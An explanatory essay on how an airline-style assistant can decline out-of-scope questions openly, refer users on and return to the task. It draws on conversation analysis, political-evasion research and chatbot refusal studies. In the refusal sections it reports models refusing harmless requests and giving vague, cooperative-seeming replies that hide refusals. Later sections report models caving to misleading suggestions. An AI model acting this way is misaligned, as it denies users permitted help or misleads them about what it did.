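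About 80 receptionists from roughly 20 surgeries attended this training, which was based on the research into patients' calls. Loughborough University reports that the share of patients who rated their experience of booking an appointment as good then rose from 76 to 95 per cent, and the share who found the receptionist helpful rose from 66 to 77 per cent, while the national figures stayed about the same.

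These are large improvements, and because the national figures stayed flat, they probably don't reflect a general rise in patient satisfaction. But this was not a randomised trial, and a surgery that sends its receptionists on a course may be making other improvements at the same time. The figures also come from the university's own submission to a national assessment of research, where it had an incentive to present its best results.

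The submission's commercial evidence is weaker. Toshiba's dealers reported "up to" 30 per cent more sales appointments after training, which leaves the typical increase unknown. Typeform, which makes online questionnaires, used the research to rewrite its question templates, and its chief executive said customers could now get more people to complete their forms. This example is the closest to a text-based assistant, but the submission gives no completion rates for it.

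Heritage and colleagues' randomised trial of "something else" is better evidence than the receptionists' results that a change of wording can improve a conversation. But the receptionists' results are promising enough to justify a similar trial.

### Explaining questions, offering the next step and referring people on

Kirby and colleagues suggest that ambulance call takers should greet callers quickly and explain that a series of questions is coming. One of their recordings shows that this may not be enough. A caller begins asking for an ambulance, and the call taker breaks in with "sorry I just need to ask you a few questions" and asks about the patient's breathing. The caller says yes, then tries to remember the name of his lung disease. The call taker had announced the questions without giving a reason for them.

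A useful explanation connects the question to what the caller wants. The Dallas dispatcher might have said, "I need to know how she's breathing so that I can send the right help." The son might still not have listened, but he would have had less reason to think that the questions were delaying his mother's ambulance. Similarly, a study of French-language calls in Quebec, which Riou and colleagues cite, suggested asking callers who say that a patient is dead "what makes you think that?" before the scripted request to describe what happened, so that they know someone has heard them.

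Explanations take time, so an assistant should save them for questions that might seem irrelevant or intrusive. Passengers understand why an airline wants to know the date of travel, but one who has just mentioned a sick father might well wonder why it wants the father's surname and the name of the hospital. The assistant can answer that objection in advance by saying, "Some fares allow free changes for a family emergency, and I'd need the hospital's name to apply for one." If the airline has no such fare, the assistant shouldn't ask for these details.

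Offering the next step matters most when the answer is no. If Thursday's flights are full, "There are no seats on Thursday" leaves the passenger to work out what to ask next, as the receptionists left their patients to do. Only the assistant can see the timetable, so it should add that there are two seats on Wednesday evening, or that it can search from another airport. Before the conversation ends, it should also state what has been settled. A passenger who has asked for a refund will want to know whether it is on its way or they still have to fill something in.

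Some requests belong to another service. Emergency call takers in the United States, for example, divert some callers whose problem isn't one for the police. A referral can fail at the receiving end, as the mediation calls show. Many callers had got the number from another organisation, and according to Stokoe they typically knew nothing about mediation. The mediators then had to explain the service to people who had never decided they wanted it.

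"Please contact a healthcare professional" would be this kind of referral for the passenger worried about warfarin. Naming the nurse or pharmacist on the father's ward would be more useful, because they can check his other medicines and test results.

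## Declining an out-of-scope request without evading it

Naming the ward's pharmacist tells the passenger where to take the question about warfarin. The assistant also has to make clear that it won't answer the question. People find saying no awkward and have many ways of softening it, some of which make it hard to tell that they have said no.

### How people say no

Suppose a friend asks for help moving house on Saturday. Someone who can't go will probably hesitate, give a reason, and perhaps offer an alternative, as in "Oh, I'd have loved to, but I'm working on Saturday. Could you use a hand on Sunday?" The friend understands that this person won't be helping on Saturday, even without hearing the word "no."

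Linguists often explain this care through face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image people try to keep up. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided it into positive face, the wish to be valued, and negative face, the wish to be left free to act. Li, Wang and colleagues review this research in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) before applying it to language models. A refusal threatens both kinds of face, because it rejects what the other person hoped for and blocks what they planned to do. Apologies, hedges and explanations limit the damage, but they also do some harm to the refuser's own image.

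The accounts people give for declining a request also differ in where they place responsibility. "I don't know how" places it on the speaker, "My boss won't let me" on somebody else, and "You shouldn't be asking" on the person who asked, which makes it the only accusation of the three.

A bare "No" to the friend would sound hostile because it leaves out everything that usually shows a refusal isn't personal. The friend has to guess the reason, and an obvious guess is that the other person can't be bothered. "No" doesn't offend anyone as an answer to "Is this seat taken?" because it gives the asker what they want.

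Some of these practices work badly on a screen. A typed reply arrives all at once, so an assistant can't hesitate. It can put other material before the refusal, but then the user has to read further to learn that the answer is no. Softening can also leave the answer unclear. "I may not be the best source on medicines" is gentle, but the passenger can't tell whether the assistant will try to answer anyway.

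Models may be prone to this kind of vagueness. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao (2026) gave people and models the same social scenarios and found that the models overused hedging and indirectness, even where people would have been warm. But the scenarios weren't about refusing requests, and Li and colleagues found no hedges when models refused harmful ones. An account and an alternative are much easier to carry over to text, since neither depends on timing or tone of voice.

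### How politicians avoid questions

Politicians have strong reasons not to answer questions. Clayman (2001) explains in *Answers and Evasions* that journalists favour unflattering or incriminating questions, and that a straightforward answer could harm a politician's policies, career or reputation. Interviewees who openly resist a question also do what Clayman calls "damage control". Those who resist covertly have less need to do this if nobody notices.

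In *Reformulating the question* (1993), Clayman examines how public figures restate a journalist's question before responding to it. A restatement can make a rambling question easier to answer, or it can avoid the question by replacing it with a more convenient one. An airline's assistant could avoid a question this way by accident. If it replied to the warfarin question with "You're asking about travelling with medication" and explained the hand luggage rules, everything it said might be correct, but the passenger still wouldn't know whether the drug was safe.

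Another device is to begin with "first", as candidates did in the 2016 Republican primary debates. In *"First" Matters*, Montiegel and Robinson (2019) explain that the word signals to the audience that an answer is coming, but only after something else. This promise makes the delay look less like an evasion. In an earlier thesis on the same debates, *"First"-Matters* (2017), Montiegel found that candidates mostly used the delay to return to something said before the question, for instance to defend themselves or criticise a rival.

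An assistant makes the same promise if it responds to the warfarin question with "First, let's get your flight sorted." The passenger will expect to hear about warfarin afterwards, so the word "first" is misleading if the assistant isn't going to discuss it.

Researchers who train programs to detect evasion have had to separate it from open refusal. A 2026 competition used 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one entry, lists the categories. A speaker who declines acknowledges the question but refuses to answer it. A speaker who dodges ignores the question, and one who deflects starts on the subject and then makes a different point. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes another entry, 59 per cent of the training examples were ambivalent replies and only 10 per cent were clear non-replies.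 Some ambivalent replies were merely general or incomplete, but the presidents evidently left their listeners unsure much more often than they told them plainly that they would get no answer.

An explanation can obscure even an open refusal. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives an example from August 1992, in which a journalist suggests that some people would have acted sooner if asked. The president replies, "I'm not going to go into that," then complains that the journalist seems interested in assigning blame. The program classed this reply as ambivalent, perhaps because the talk about blame looked like part of an answer. The explanation also shifts responsibility to the person who asked, which might suit a president under attack but would be a strange way to treat a worried passenger.

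### When listeners notice a dodge

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested how easily people miss an evasion. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker was asked about health care in one version and illegal drugs in the other, but gave the same answer about universal health care in both. Viewers then chose which of four questions they thought the speaker had been asked.

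When the answer fitted the question, 85 per cent of viewers correctly identified the question. When the question was about drugs, only 45 per cent did, and most of the others thought it had been about health care. Whether viewers who were shown the dodge remembered the question depended heavily on their instructions. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered, 69 per cent remembered it, compared with 25 per cent of those told to consider whether they liked the speakers. With no instruction, 39 per cent remembered it, which suggests that people don't usually check.

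A second experiment, with 243 people, added a question about the War on Terror. The answer about health care was so far off that subject that 70 per cent of listeners remembered the question, compared with 54 per cent when the question was about drugs. They also thought worse of the speaker. On a six-point scale covering trust, liking, honesty and ability, the speaker averaged 2.75 after this blatant dodge, 3.28 after the subtler dodge of the drugs question and 3.46 after a proper answer. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

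In the third experiment, a speaker who answered the right question with many "um"s and "uh"s scored 2.78, while one who answered the wrong question smoothly scored 3.24. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they will sometimes rate a fluent evasion above a clumsy honest reply.

In the last experiment, 88 per cent of viewers remembered the question after a dodge when it was displayed on the screen during the answer, up from 39 per cent when it wasn't. An AI assistant's users can usually see their question too, above the reply. They also wrote the question and want to know the answer, while Rogers and Norton's participants were watching other people talk. Both differences should make a dodge easier to spot in a chat.

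Some dodges will still succeed. The experiments measured whether people remembered the question, but someone can remember a question without realising that a reply fails to answer it, especially when they don't know what a proper answer would contain. The passenger might take "Warfarin is one of the most widely prescribed blood thinners" to mean that it is safe for their father, although the statement isn't about him.

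### A test for evasion

A designer can check a reply for evasion by asking whether a user could tell from the reply alone that the assistant didn't answer the question and where else to ask it.

The first part concerns what the reply makes clear, so nobody has to decide whether the model meant to avoid the question. An assistant that misunderstands a question can mislead a user as badly as one told to avoid it. "I can't advise on medicines" passes, and "Everyone's health is different, so it's always good to be well informed" fails.

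The second part of the test matters most when the user may not know where to go. Someone who asks a recipe assistant for football scores can find them without being told where to look. The passenger, though, may not realise that the ward's pharmacist will talk to relatives, or may be worrying at midnight about whether to ring anyone. Anthropic has Claude tell users by default what it can't help with, which covers the first part and makes the second easier because users at least know they need to look elsewhere.

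A simpler rule would count any reply without the requested information as evasive. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar rule to penalise evasive answers during training. Its definition covers replies that avoid the question with vague descriptions, generic restatements or partial information. In one example, the question is when a certain English chemist died, so the answer has to include a year. The rule works well for questions a model should be able to answer. But the checking program is also instructed to mark an answer as evasive if it "fails to provide the required information", and an honest "I can't help with that" doesn't provide it either. Applying the rule to out-of-scope questions would therefore penalise the assistant for declining openly.

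The test doesn't measure kindness. "Can't answer that. Ask a pharmacist." would pass, and a worried passenger might still find it cold.

### What users think of refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared four styles of chatbot refusal in an early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024). The baseline was a brief refusal with no reason, and the others were factual, diverting and opinionated. One part of the study covered technical limitations and the other restrictions set by policy. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating than the others and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

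That study dates from when chatbots refused differently. Li and colleagues found that models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. The finding about diversion is still useful, but a designer who applied it carelessly could make an assistant evasive, because a diversion is an evasion unless the assistant also says what it isn't doing. "I can't get you the football scores, but I can suggest some snacks for the match" diverts the user openly. Without the first clause, the reply wouldn't tell the user that the assistant had declined the request.

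Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested both open and hidden refusals. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who judged 3,840 pairs of queries and replies. Each participant read a query together with a motive for asking it. For example, they might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone who wanted jokes to turn against particular groups. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance:

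- **Direct refusal:** says only that it can't answer.
- **Refusal with an explanation:** declines and gives the reason.
- **Redirection:** declines, then offers something related.
- **Partial compliance:** gives general information on the subject, but no specifics and no sign that it is refusing.
- **Full compliance:** answers the question completely.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, followed by explanation and redirection, with direct refusal last. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Participants' reactions depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations, and hardly at all on their motive.

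Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users both safe and satisfied. But they define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which makes it a form of evasion. Participants rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, although only the direct refusal made clear what was happening. Some may have valued the general information, and others, like many of the people watching the mock debate, may not have noticed that anything was missing, but the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

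An assistant can comply partially without being evasive if it says what it is leaving out. Suppose a passenger asks whether they can take their father's insulin on board and how much he should inject during the flight. The assistant can explain the baggage rules, say that it can't advise on the dose, and suggest asking his diabetes nurse. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a reply like this, so their results don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the assistant refused openly.

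Zheng and colleagues also examined six systems that score replies. Five were reward models, which developers use in training to steer a model towards replies that people are likely to prefer, and the sixth was GPT-4o as a judge. These systems often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, and several gave direct refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. The nine chatbots in the study seldom used partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue it, which is true if the aim is to match users' ratings. But raising the score for vague replies would also reward models for hiding refusals, so developers would do better to raise it only for partial answers that say what is missing.

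### Evidence from real choices

Zheng and colleagues' participants were playing assigned parts. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people's choices between replies to their own prompts. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons and trained a program to sort the replies into five types. The program classified 88 per cent of the test examples correctly.

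Pasch distinguished between ethical reasons for holding back and technical ones, such as having no access to current information. An assistant that refuses gives no real answer, while one that adds a disclaimer mentions a limit and then tries to answer.

| Type of reply | Example | Chosen as better, all comparisons | Chosen as better, against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | Names the capital of France | 36% | not given |
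| Ethical disclaimer | Discourages gambling, then supplies the betting formula | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | Can't be sure of a football team's line-up, but suggests a likely one | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | Has no live data, so can't give the price of gold | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | Won't explain how to hack a computer | 8% | 4% |

Of the responses in these studies, the disclaimers come closest to open partial compliance. They did somewhat worse than ordinary replies, but much better than refusals. This suggests that an assistant can admit a limit and keep most of its users' goodwill if it also offers part of an answer.

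People chose technical refusals slightly more often when the refusals were closer in meaning to the user's prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points, while making refusals longer had no clear effect. An assistant should therefore name what it is declining, as in "I can't advise on warfarin", but probably needn't explain itself at length. Better wording won't make refusals popular, though, because a technical refusal still lowered a reply's chance of being chosen by about 21 points after allowing for the model and the length of the reply.

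These choices show what people liked, which may not be what served them best. Someone who asks for the price of gold may prefer a response that gives a number, even an invented one, to a response explaining that the model has no live data.

### How far this reaches harmless requests

Most of this research is about requests that a model might classify as harmful, but a passenger who asks an airline about warfarin has done nothing wrong. The study by Zheng and colleagues is closer to this situation than its subject suggests, because its queries were worded neutrally and half of the motives were harmless. However, a passenger who asks an airline about a medicine may half expect a refusal, while someone who asks a general chatbot for a few jokes has no reason to. Expectations mattered more than any other factor in that study, so an ordinary out-of-scope refusal should disappoint people less.

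Pasch's technical refusals are probably the closest match, because in them the chatbot states its limits and doesn't criticise the user. But they came from general chatbots, and the user could often see a rival model answer the same prompt, whereas an airline's customer has no second reply to compare. The 21-point drop therefore probably overstates how much a customer minds, though only a study of assistants with a restricted job could show by how much.

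A refusal is worse when it also implies that a harmless question was improper. About 70 per cent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool hadn't flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. People chose these refusals 7 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the tool had flagged the prompt.

Li and colleagues show how common that implication is. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70 per cent appealed to ethics or the law, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's own rules, and 1 per cent said it lacked the ability. An out-of-scope refusal should nearly always use one of the last two reasons, because the limit comes from the assistant's job and not from anything the user did. The models in this study had little occasion to use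 those reasons, so the results can't show how well they would, but they do show which habits an operator's instructions may have to override.

Those habits include a disapproving tone where it can do real harm. Even in responses about suicide and self-harm, where the models expressed the most sympathy, about 40 per cent of the refusals presented the request as wrong. But 55 per cent of all refusals offered to help with something else, and 39 per cent provided a safer alternative. Li and colleagues analysed only the wording, so they can't say how users felt about these responses.

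### Do assistants evade?

Models usually refuse plainly harmful requests clearly, and Li and colleagues classed 90 per cent of the refusals as explicit. Milder requests may bring out more evasion. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examined how models responded when users asked them to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some cooperation but never did what the user had asked. The two results may differ because a model has an obvious reason to refuse to help with a violent crime, but little reason to refuse to repeat a passage from an encyclopedia. Out-of-scope questions are more like the encyclopedia request.

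A clarifying question is another way of not answering. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into them, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The paper uses "derail" for a reply that asks for clarification instead of answering, not for one that changes the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 derailed on 60 of 100 requests and Llama 3.3 70B on 42, while none of the other four did so more than five times.

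When Jalal-Kamali used the same prompts to press all six models harder to go along with the request, their responses differed again. Opus refused and offered an alternative 91 per cent of the time, while Llama did so 12 per cent of the time. An operator who changes the model behind an assistant therefore can't assume that the new one will decline requests in the same way.

Jalal-Kamali also examined the internal activity of Llama, whose weights are public. The activity just before a reply was a good indication of whether the model would ask a question or answer, and altering it made the model ask more or less often. Differences in how ambiguous the prompts were didn't explain the whole pattern. Asking for clarification is therefore partly a tendency of the model, and users may get questions that have little to do with whether their request was unclear.

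A clarifying question isn't evasive by itself, because it clearly isn't an answer. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports that when a journalist asked a president about someone's role in Syria in July 2017, the president replied, "Whose role?" A clarifying question becomes a problem if the person clarifies and still gets no answer. If the airline's assistant asks how old the father is and what other medicines he takes, the passenger will expect an opinion once they have found out. An assistant that is going to decline whatever the passenger says should decline before asking for these details.

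### Three replies about warfarin

The assistant could give the passenger a bare refusal: "I can't answer medical questions."

The assistant could evade the question: "Warfarin is a widely used medicine, and hospitals keep a close eye on their patients, so your dad is in good hands. Would you like the 9.40 or the 15.15 on Thursday?"

Or the assistant could decline openly by saying, "I can't tell you whether warfarin is safe for your dad. I'm the airline's booking assistant, and the answer depends on his health and other medicines. The nurse or pharmacist on his ward can check those for you. For Thursday, would you like the 9.40 or the 15.15?"

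The bare reply is honest and easy to understand, so it passes the first part of the test. It fails the second part because the passenger still has to work out whom to ask. It also treats a question about a sick father as a forbidden topic and doesn't mention the flight.

The evasive reply is the warmest of the three and probably the most dangerous. It stays on the subject, as the successful dodges in the debate experiments did, and gives the kind of general information that participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred to a refusal. But the assistant never says that it can't judge whether the drug is safe. "In good hands" sounds like a yes, and a passenger who heard it that way might not tell the ward that their father has had a bad fall.

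The open reply puts the refusal first and names the medicine, so the passenger knows at once which question the assistant isn't answering. The assistant accounts for the refusal by citing its job and what it doesn't know, without suggesting that the passenger was wrong to ask. It refers the passenger to people who can find out. Adding "I'm sorry" would be reasonable but could start to sound automatic, because the assistant has already said it is sorry about the father.

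The passenger's next message can show whether they understood. If they reply "OK, I'll ring the ward. The 9.40, please", they are treating the question as unanswered and the booking as still open. If they reply "That's a relief", they think the assistant has told them the drug is safe, and it should correct them before it books anything.

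## Returning to the task and repairing a redirection that went wrong

A passenger who has agreed to ring the ward about warfarin still has a ticket for Saturday, and the assistant usually has to bring the conversation back to it. In ordinary talk, a word or two is often enough to do this. People also have ways of correcting someone who has misunderstood what belongs to the task, and researchers have begun to test whether language models respond to these corrections.

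### "But anyway"

Conversation analysts call a return to unfinished talk a resumption, and speakers usually mark it, as they do a new topic. *Resumptions as multimodal achievements in conversational (story)tellings* (Helisten, 2017) examined video recordings of English speakers who returned to a story after something had halted it. The study focuses on returns that began with "but" or "anyway", and the two words seemed largely interchangeable in these returns. Speakers also used their voices and bodies to mark the return.

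Olguín mentions similar words in other languages, such as Dutch *maar* and Estonian *no(h)*. English "so" can be used slightly differently, to introduce a pending matter that hasn't come up yet. Speakers can also name the unfinished matter, as in Sacks's example of the "automobile discussion".

These words can affect how the other person hears the talk in between. In one telephone call, Hyla is telling her friend Nancy how she found out about a play, and mentions the name of the theatre. Nancy says she has never heard of it. Hyla says "I hadn't either," takes a breath, says "But anyways" and goes on with her story. *The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* points out that resuming this way treats Nancy's remark, after the fact, as an interruption.

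Returning to a topic with "anyway" treats the talk just before it as an interruption. This does no harm between friends discussing a theatre, but an assistant that wrote "Anyway, about Thursday" after a passenger had mentioned their sick father would be treating him as an interruption. The assistant could instead ask, "For Thursday, would you like the 9.40 or the 15.15?" This returns to the booking by naming the unfinished matter, without judging what the passenger said.

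### Answering and returning in one message

Hyla replies to Nancy and returns to the story in a single turn. *The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* collects 27 turns from 24 British and American telephone calls in which the speaker closes one matter and opens another. Each time, the speaker first responds to the old matter in a way that could end it, then takes an audible breath and starts the new one, often with a word such as "listen" and a jump in pitch. In one case, Shirley says she isn't surprised by her friend's terrible week, breathes in, and says, "Listen, something very very cute happened last night." Her pitch rises from about 120 hertz to more than 250.

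The breath discourages the other person from speaking and separates the two matters. Without it, the conversation can stall. In another extract, Shirley sums up a sad story about a friend's mother and stops. Her listener says nothing for 0.7 seconds, and Shirley has to begin again with "But, so how are you?"

People usually settle on a new topic over several turns. The paper suggests that a speaker who changes it within one turn may need to mark the change more heavily, because the other person has no chance to negotiate. The same ought to apply to an assistant, whose messages very often answer one thing and then ask about another. It can't signal the change by breathing in or raising its voice, so it has to use layout and wording.

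Suppose a passenger who is choosing a seat asks whether a rucksack counts as hand luggage. If the assistant replies, "Yes, if it fits under the seat. Would you like the window?", the passenger may wonder what the window has to do with the rucksack. The assistant can avoid this confusion by starting a new paragraph with "For your seat, would you like 14A by the window or 14C on the aisle?"

The answer should also come before the assistant's own question. If the assistant asks about the seat and then explains the luggage rules, the passenger has to read past that question to find out whether the assistant answered theirs. The message also ends on luggage, although the assistant is waiting for a reply about the seat.

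### How much to say after a break

A tangent can last one message or take the user away for an hour. Chevalley and Bangerter (2010), in *Suspending and Reinstating Joint Activities With Dialogue*, studied how the length of an interruption affects the way people resume a conversation. They found 107 interruptions in the Switchboard telephone calls, most often caused by children. In one, Diane breaks off a story to tell someone in the room that she'll be over in a second, then repeats her last few words and carries on. In another, Ann leaves Ben waiting for more than two minutes. When she returns, she checks that he is still there, apologises and explains, and Ben restarts the conversation with a broader remark about the news.

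Chevalley and Bangerter divided the interruptions at the median length, 7.1 seconds. People continued directly from the last remark after 59 per cent of the shorter interruptions and 23 per cent of the longer ones. They repeated some of their last words after 22 per cent of the shorter interruptions and 4 per cent of the longer ones.

In an experiment with similar results, pairs of strangers discussed bird flu by telephone while an experimenter twice interrupted one of them with an invented problem about a questionnaire. Short interruptions suspended the topic for an average of 25 seconds, and long ones for 56. Speakers used phrases such as "where was I" or "you were saying" in 47 per cent of returns to the topic after short interruptions and 79 per cent after long ones. Only 19 pairs provided usable comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

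A typed conversation probably needs less of a reminder after a minute's break than a telephone call does, because the user can scroll up to see where they were, but it may need more after an afternoon. The politeness carries over less well to an assistant. Both studies found more of it after longer breaks, when someone had kept the other person waiting. An assistant that has followed the user's own tangent has kept nobody waiting, so an apology would be odd.

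After a single question about warfarin, "For Thursday" is enough of a link. Suppose instead that the passenger returns after forty minutes and writes, "Sorry, was on the phone to the ward. They're checking his tablets." The assistant could reply:

"I'm glad they're looking into it. You were moving your Saturday flight to Thursday and hadn't picked a time. The 9.40 and the 15.15 both still have seats. Which would you like?"

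### Who corrects whom

Sometimes an assistant returns to the task too soon because it has mistaken part of the task for a tangent. Conversation analysts use the term "repair" for the ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. In 1977, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks described how repair is organised. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) summarise that account in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* before applying it to language models. When something causes trouble, either person can signal the problem and either can solve it, as these invented exchanges at an airline desk show.

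| Who signals the problem | Who solves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | "I'm flying on Tuesday, sorry, Thursday." |
| The listener | The speaker | "I'm flying on Thursday." "Which Thursday?" "The 14th." |
| The speaker | The listener | "I'm flying to, oh, what's it called?" "Faro?" |
| The listener | The listener | "I'm flying on Thursday the 15th." "Thursday's the 14th." |

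Jim's question about which gun Bonnie wanted belongs in the second row. In most situations, people prefer to let speakers correct themselves, so "Thursday the 15th?" is gentler than "Thursday's the 14th". It points to the trouble and leaves the passenger to find the mistake. The question is also safer for an assistant, since it may be unclear whether the passenger has the wrong day or the wrong date.

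Some misunderstandings become apparent only in the reply. A passenger might mention the hospital, for example, and realise from the reply that the assistant has wrongly treated the remark as a tangent. If the passenger then says "No, this is about the booking", analysts call the correction a third-position repair, because it comes after the original remark and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, quotes Schegloff's description of third position as "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", or shared understanding. If the passenger doesn't correct the assistant, or the assistant ignores the correction, the misunderstanding may continue.

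### Five models under challenge

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how models react when a user questions an answer. They used 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges crayons in 16 rows, with minus six crayons in each, and the model must work out how many she has. A sensible listener would query the number, but the models rarely did. The models answered 85 to 98 per cent of the solvable problems correctly but responded appropriately to only 18 to 45 per cent of the unsolvable ones.

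After each answer, the researchers tried three challenges, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model's answer was correct, or suggested another answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?" The first two challenges are justified when the model is wrong. The third is always misleading, because the researchers deliberately chose a number that wasn't the solution to any of the problems.

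| Model | Solvable problems: correct answers kept | Unsolvable problems: wrong answers put right | Unsolvable problems: how much the suggestion increased answers of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% | hardly at all |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% | 17 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% after the suggestion | 200 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 57–69% | 45–52% | 54 times |
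| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | about 20–30% | 44 times |

The ranges cover the different challenges. The last column compares the suggestion with the average for the other two challenges.

GPT-4o is the know-it-all of the title. Misleading suggestions barely affected it, but it also kept about three quarters of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems. Claude is the second-guesser, and answered "36" to 1,127 of the unsolvable problems. The nickname is a little unfair, since Claude kept nearly all its correct answers to solvable problems and gave in mainly on the unsolvable ones, which had no right answer. DeepSeek abandoned correct answers much more readily than Claude. An appendix lists its accuracy on solvable problems after the challenges as 37 per cent, but the retention rates in the main results imply about 60 per cent.

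Lachenmaier and colleagues call all three challenges third-position repair, which they define as the original speaker clarifying something after a response has shown a misunderstanding. But "Are you sure?" doesn't clarify anything, so the test measures how readily a model changes its answers when challenged. They cite an earlier study by Balaraman and colleagues (2023) that is closer to the passenger's case, in which GPT models often failed to use a user's correction properly. Some of the five models in the 2026 paper already had successors when it appeared, and maths problems have definite answers, unlike most conversation.

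The contrast is still useful for designing an assistant, because the two faults need opposite corrections. A stubborn assistant would respond to "No, this is about the booking" by repeating that it can only help with bookings. One that yields too easily would accept anything the passenger said next, including that the airline had promised a free change. The assistant should believe passengers when they explain what they meant, because they know that. But they may well be wrong about the fare rules, so it should check those.

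### When a refused user explains

A second study, *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), introduced CarryOnBench, a test in which the user's follow-up adds information. It is built on 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, someone asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 other models. For each request, the researchers had a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the real purpose, and they measured how much of it each model supplied.

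The models' first replies covered 11 to 38 per cent of the checklist. A single reply covered 25 to 72 per cent when the user stated the innocent purpose at the start. When the purpose emerged later, the whole conversation covered 37 to 75 per cent, and 13 of the 14 models covered more than they had in the single reply.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that context built up over a conversation works better than stating the purpose at once. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the models in the longer conversations had several replies in which to cover the checklist. A fairer comparison is with conversations where the user kept talking but never explained, and it shows a clear benefit from explaining. GPT-5.4 covered 65 per cent of the checklist when the user explained and 43 per cent when the user did not. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 50 and 29 per cent.

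Replies covered 16 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average when the user explained the purpose, and 15 points more when the user asked again with the purpose included. They covered 7 points less when the user merely objected or reworded the request. Coverage was lowest after remarks such as "I see, okay". Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the models growing more cautious, but such remarks don't ask for anything, so a short reply may have been appropriate.

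With recovery, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply also rose, from 8 to 12 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4 to 22 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 65 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. This is probably partly because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. Models also sometimes seemed to recover but largely repeated what they had already supplied. GPT-5-mini did this more than the other proprietary models.

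An airline's assistant risks much less by believing an explanation. If it wrongly accepts that a remark about a hospital concerns the travel date, it has wasted a message. The finding about objections is more worrying for its designers, because a passenger who has been misunderstood may well write "That's not what I asked" without explaining further. The assistant should then reread the earlier messages for what it missed and, if it still can't tell, ask, "Sorry, what have I got wrong?" If it repeats the refusal, the passenger has to work out what kind of explanation might succeed.

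### Keeping the tangent within reach

An assistant can repair a mistaken redirection more easily if it still has the remark it misjudged, but Sinha and colleagues' rule of dropping earlier messages could delete that remark. *Context-Agent* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic method, which stores a conversation as a set of trees, with one tree for each topic and a branch for each line of talk within it.

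When a message arrives, a small model classifies it as continuing the current topic, returning to an old one or starting a new one. The system then looks for the most similar earlier exchange in that topic and, if necessary, either opens a new branch or returns to an existing one. The main model receives the current branch in full, with summaries of everything else. In the airline conversation, the warfarin question could have its own branch, and the assistant would keep a line or two about the medicine while the passenger chose a flight.

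Hu and colleagues tested this on 405 conversations that language models drafted and people edited. The conversations were about everyday planning and programming, and each ended in a task that depended on what came earlier. Each model's score was the share of checkpoints it met.

| Model | Whole history | Last four exchanges only | Topic trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
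| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.3% | 42.8% | 69.3% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 71.5% | 45.1% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.1% | 44.0% | 71.4% |

The trees also roughly halved the text the main model had to read, but replies in 20-exchange conversations took 13.5 seconds instead of 12.5. The gains over keeping the whole history are modest, and they come from a test that Hu and colleagues designed for the kind of conversation their system handles. The losses from keeping only the last four exchanges are much larger. For a short booking, keeping the whole conversation may be good enough.

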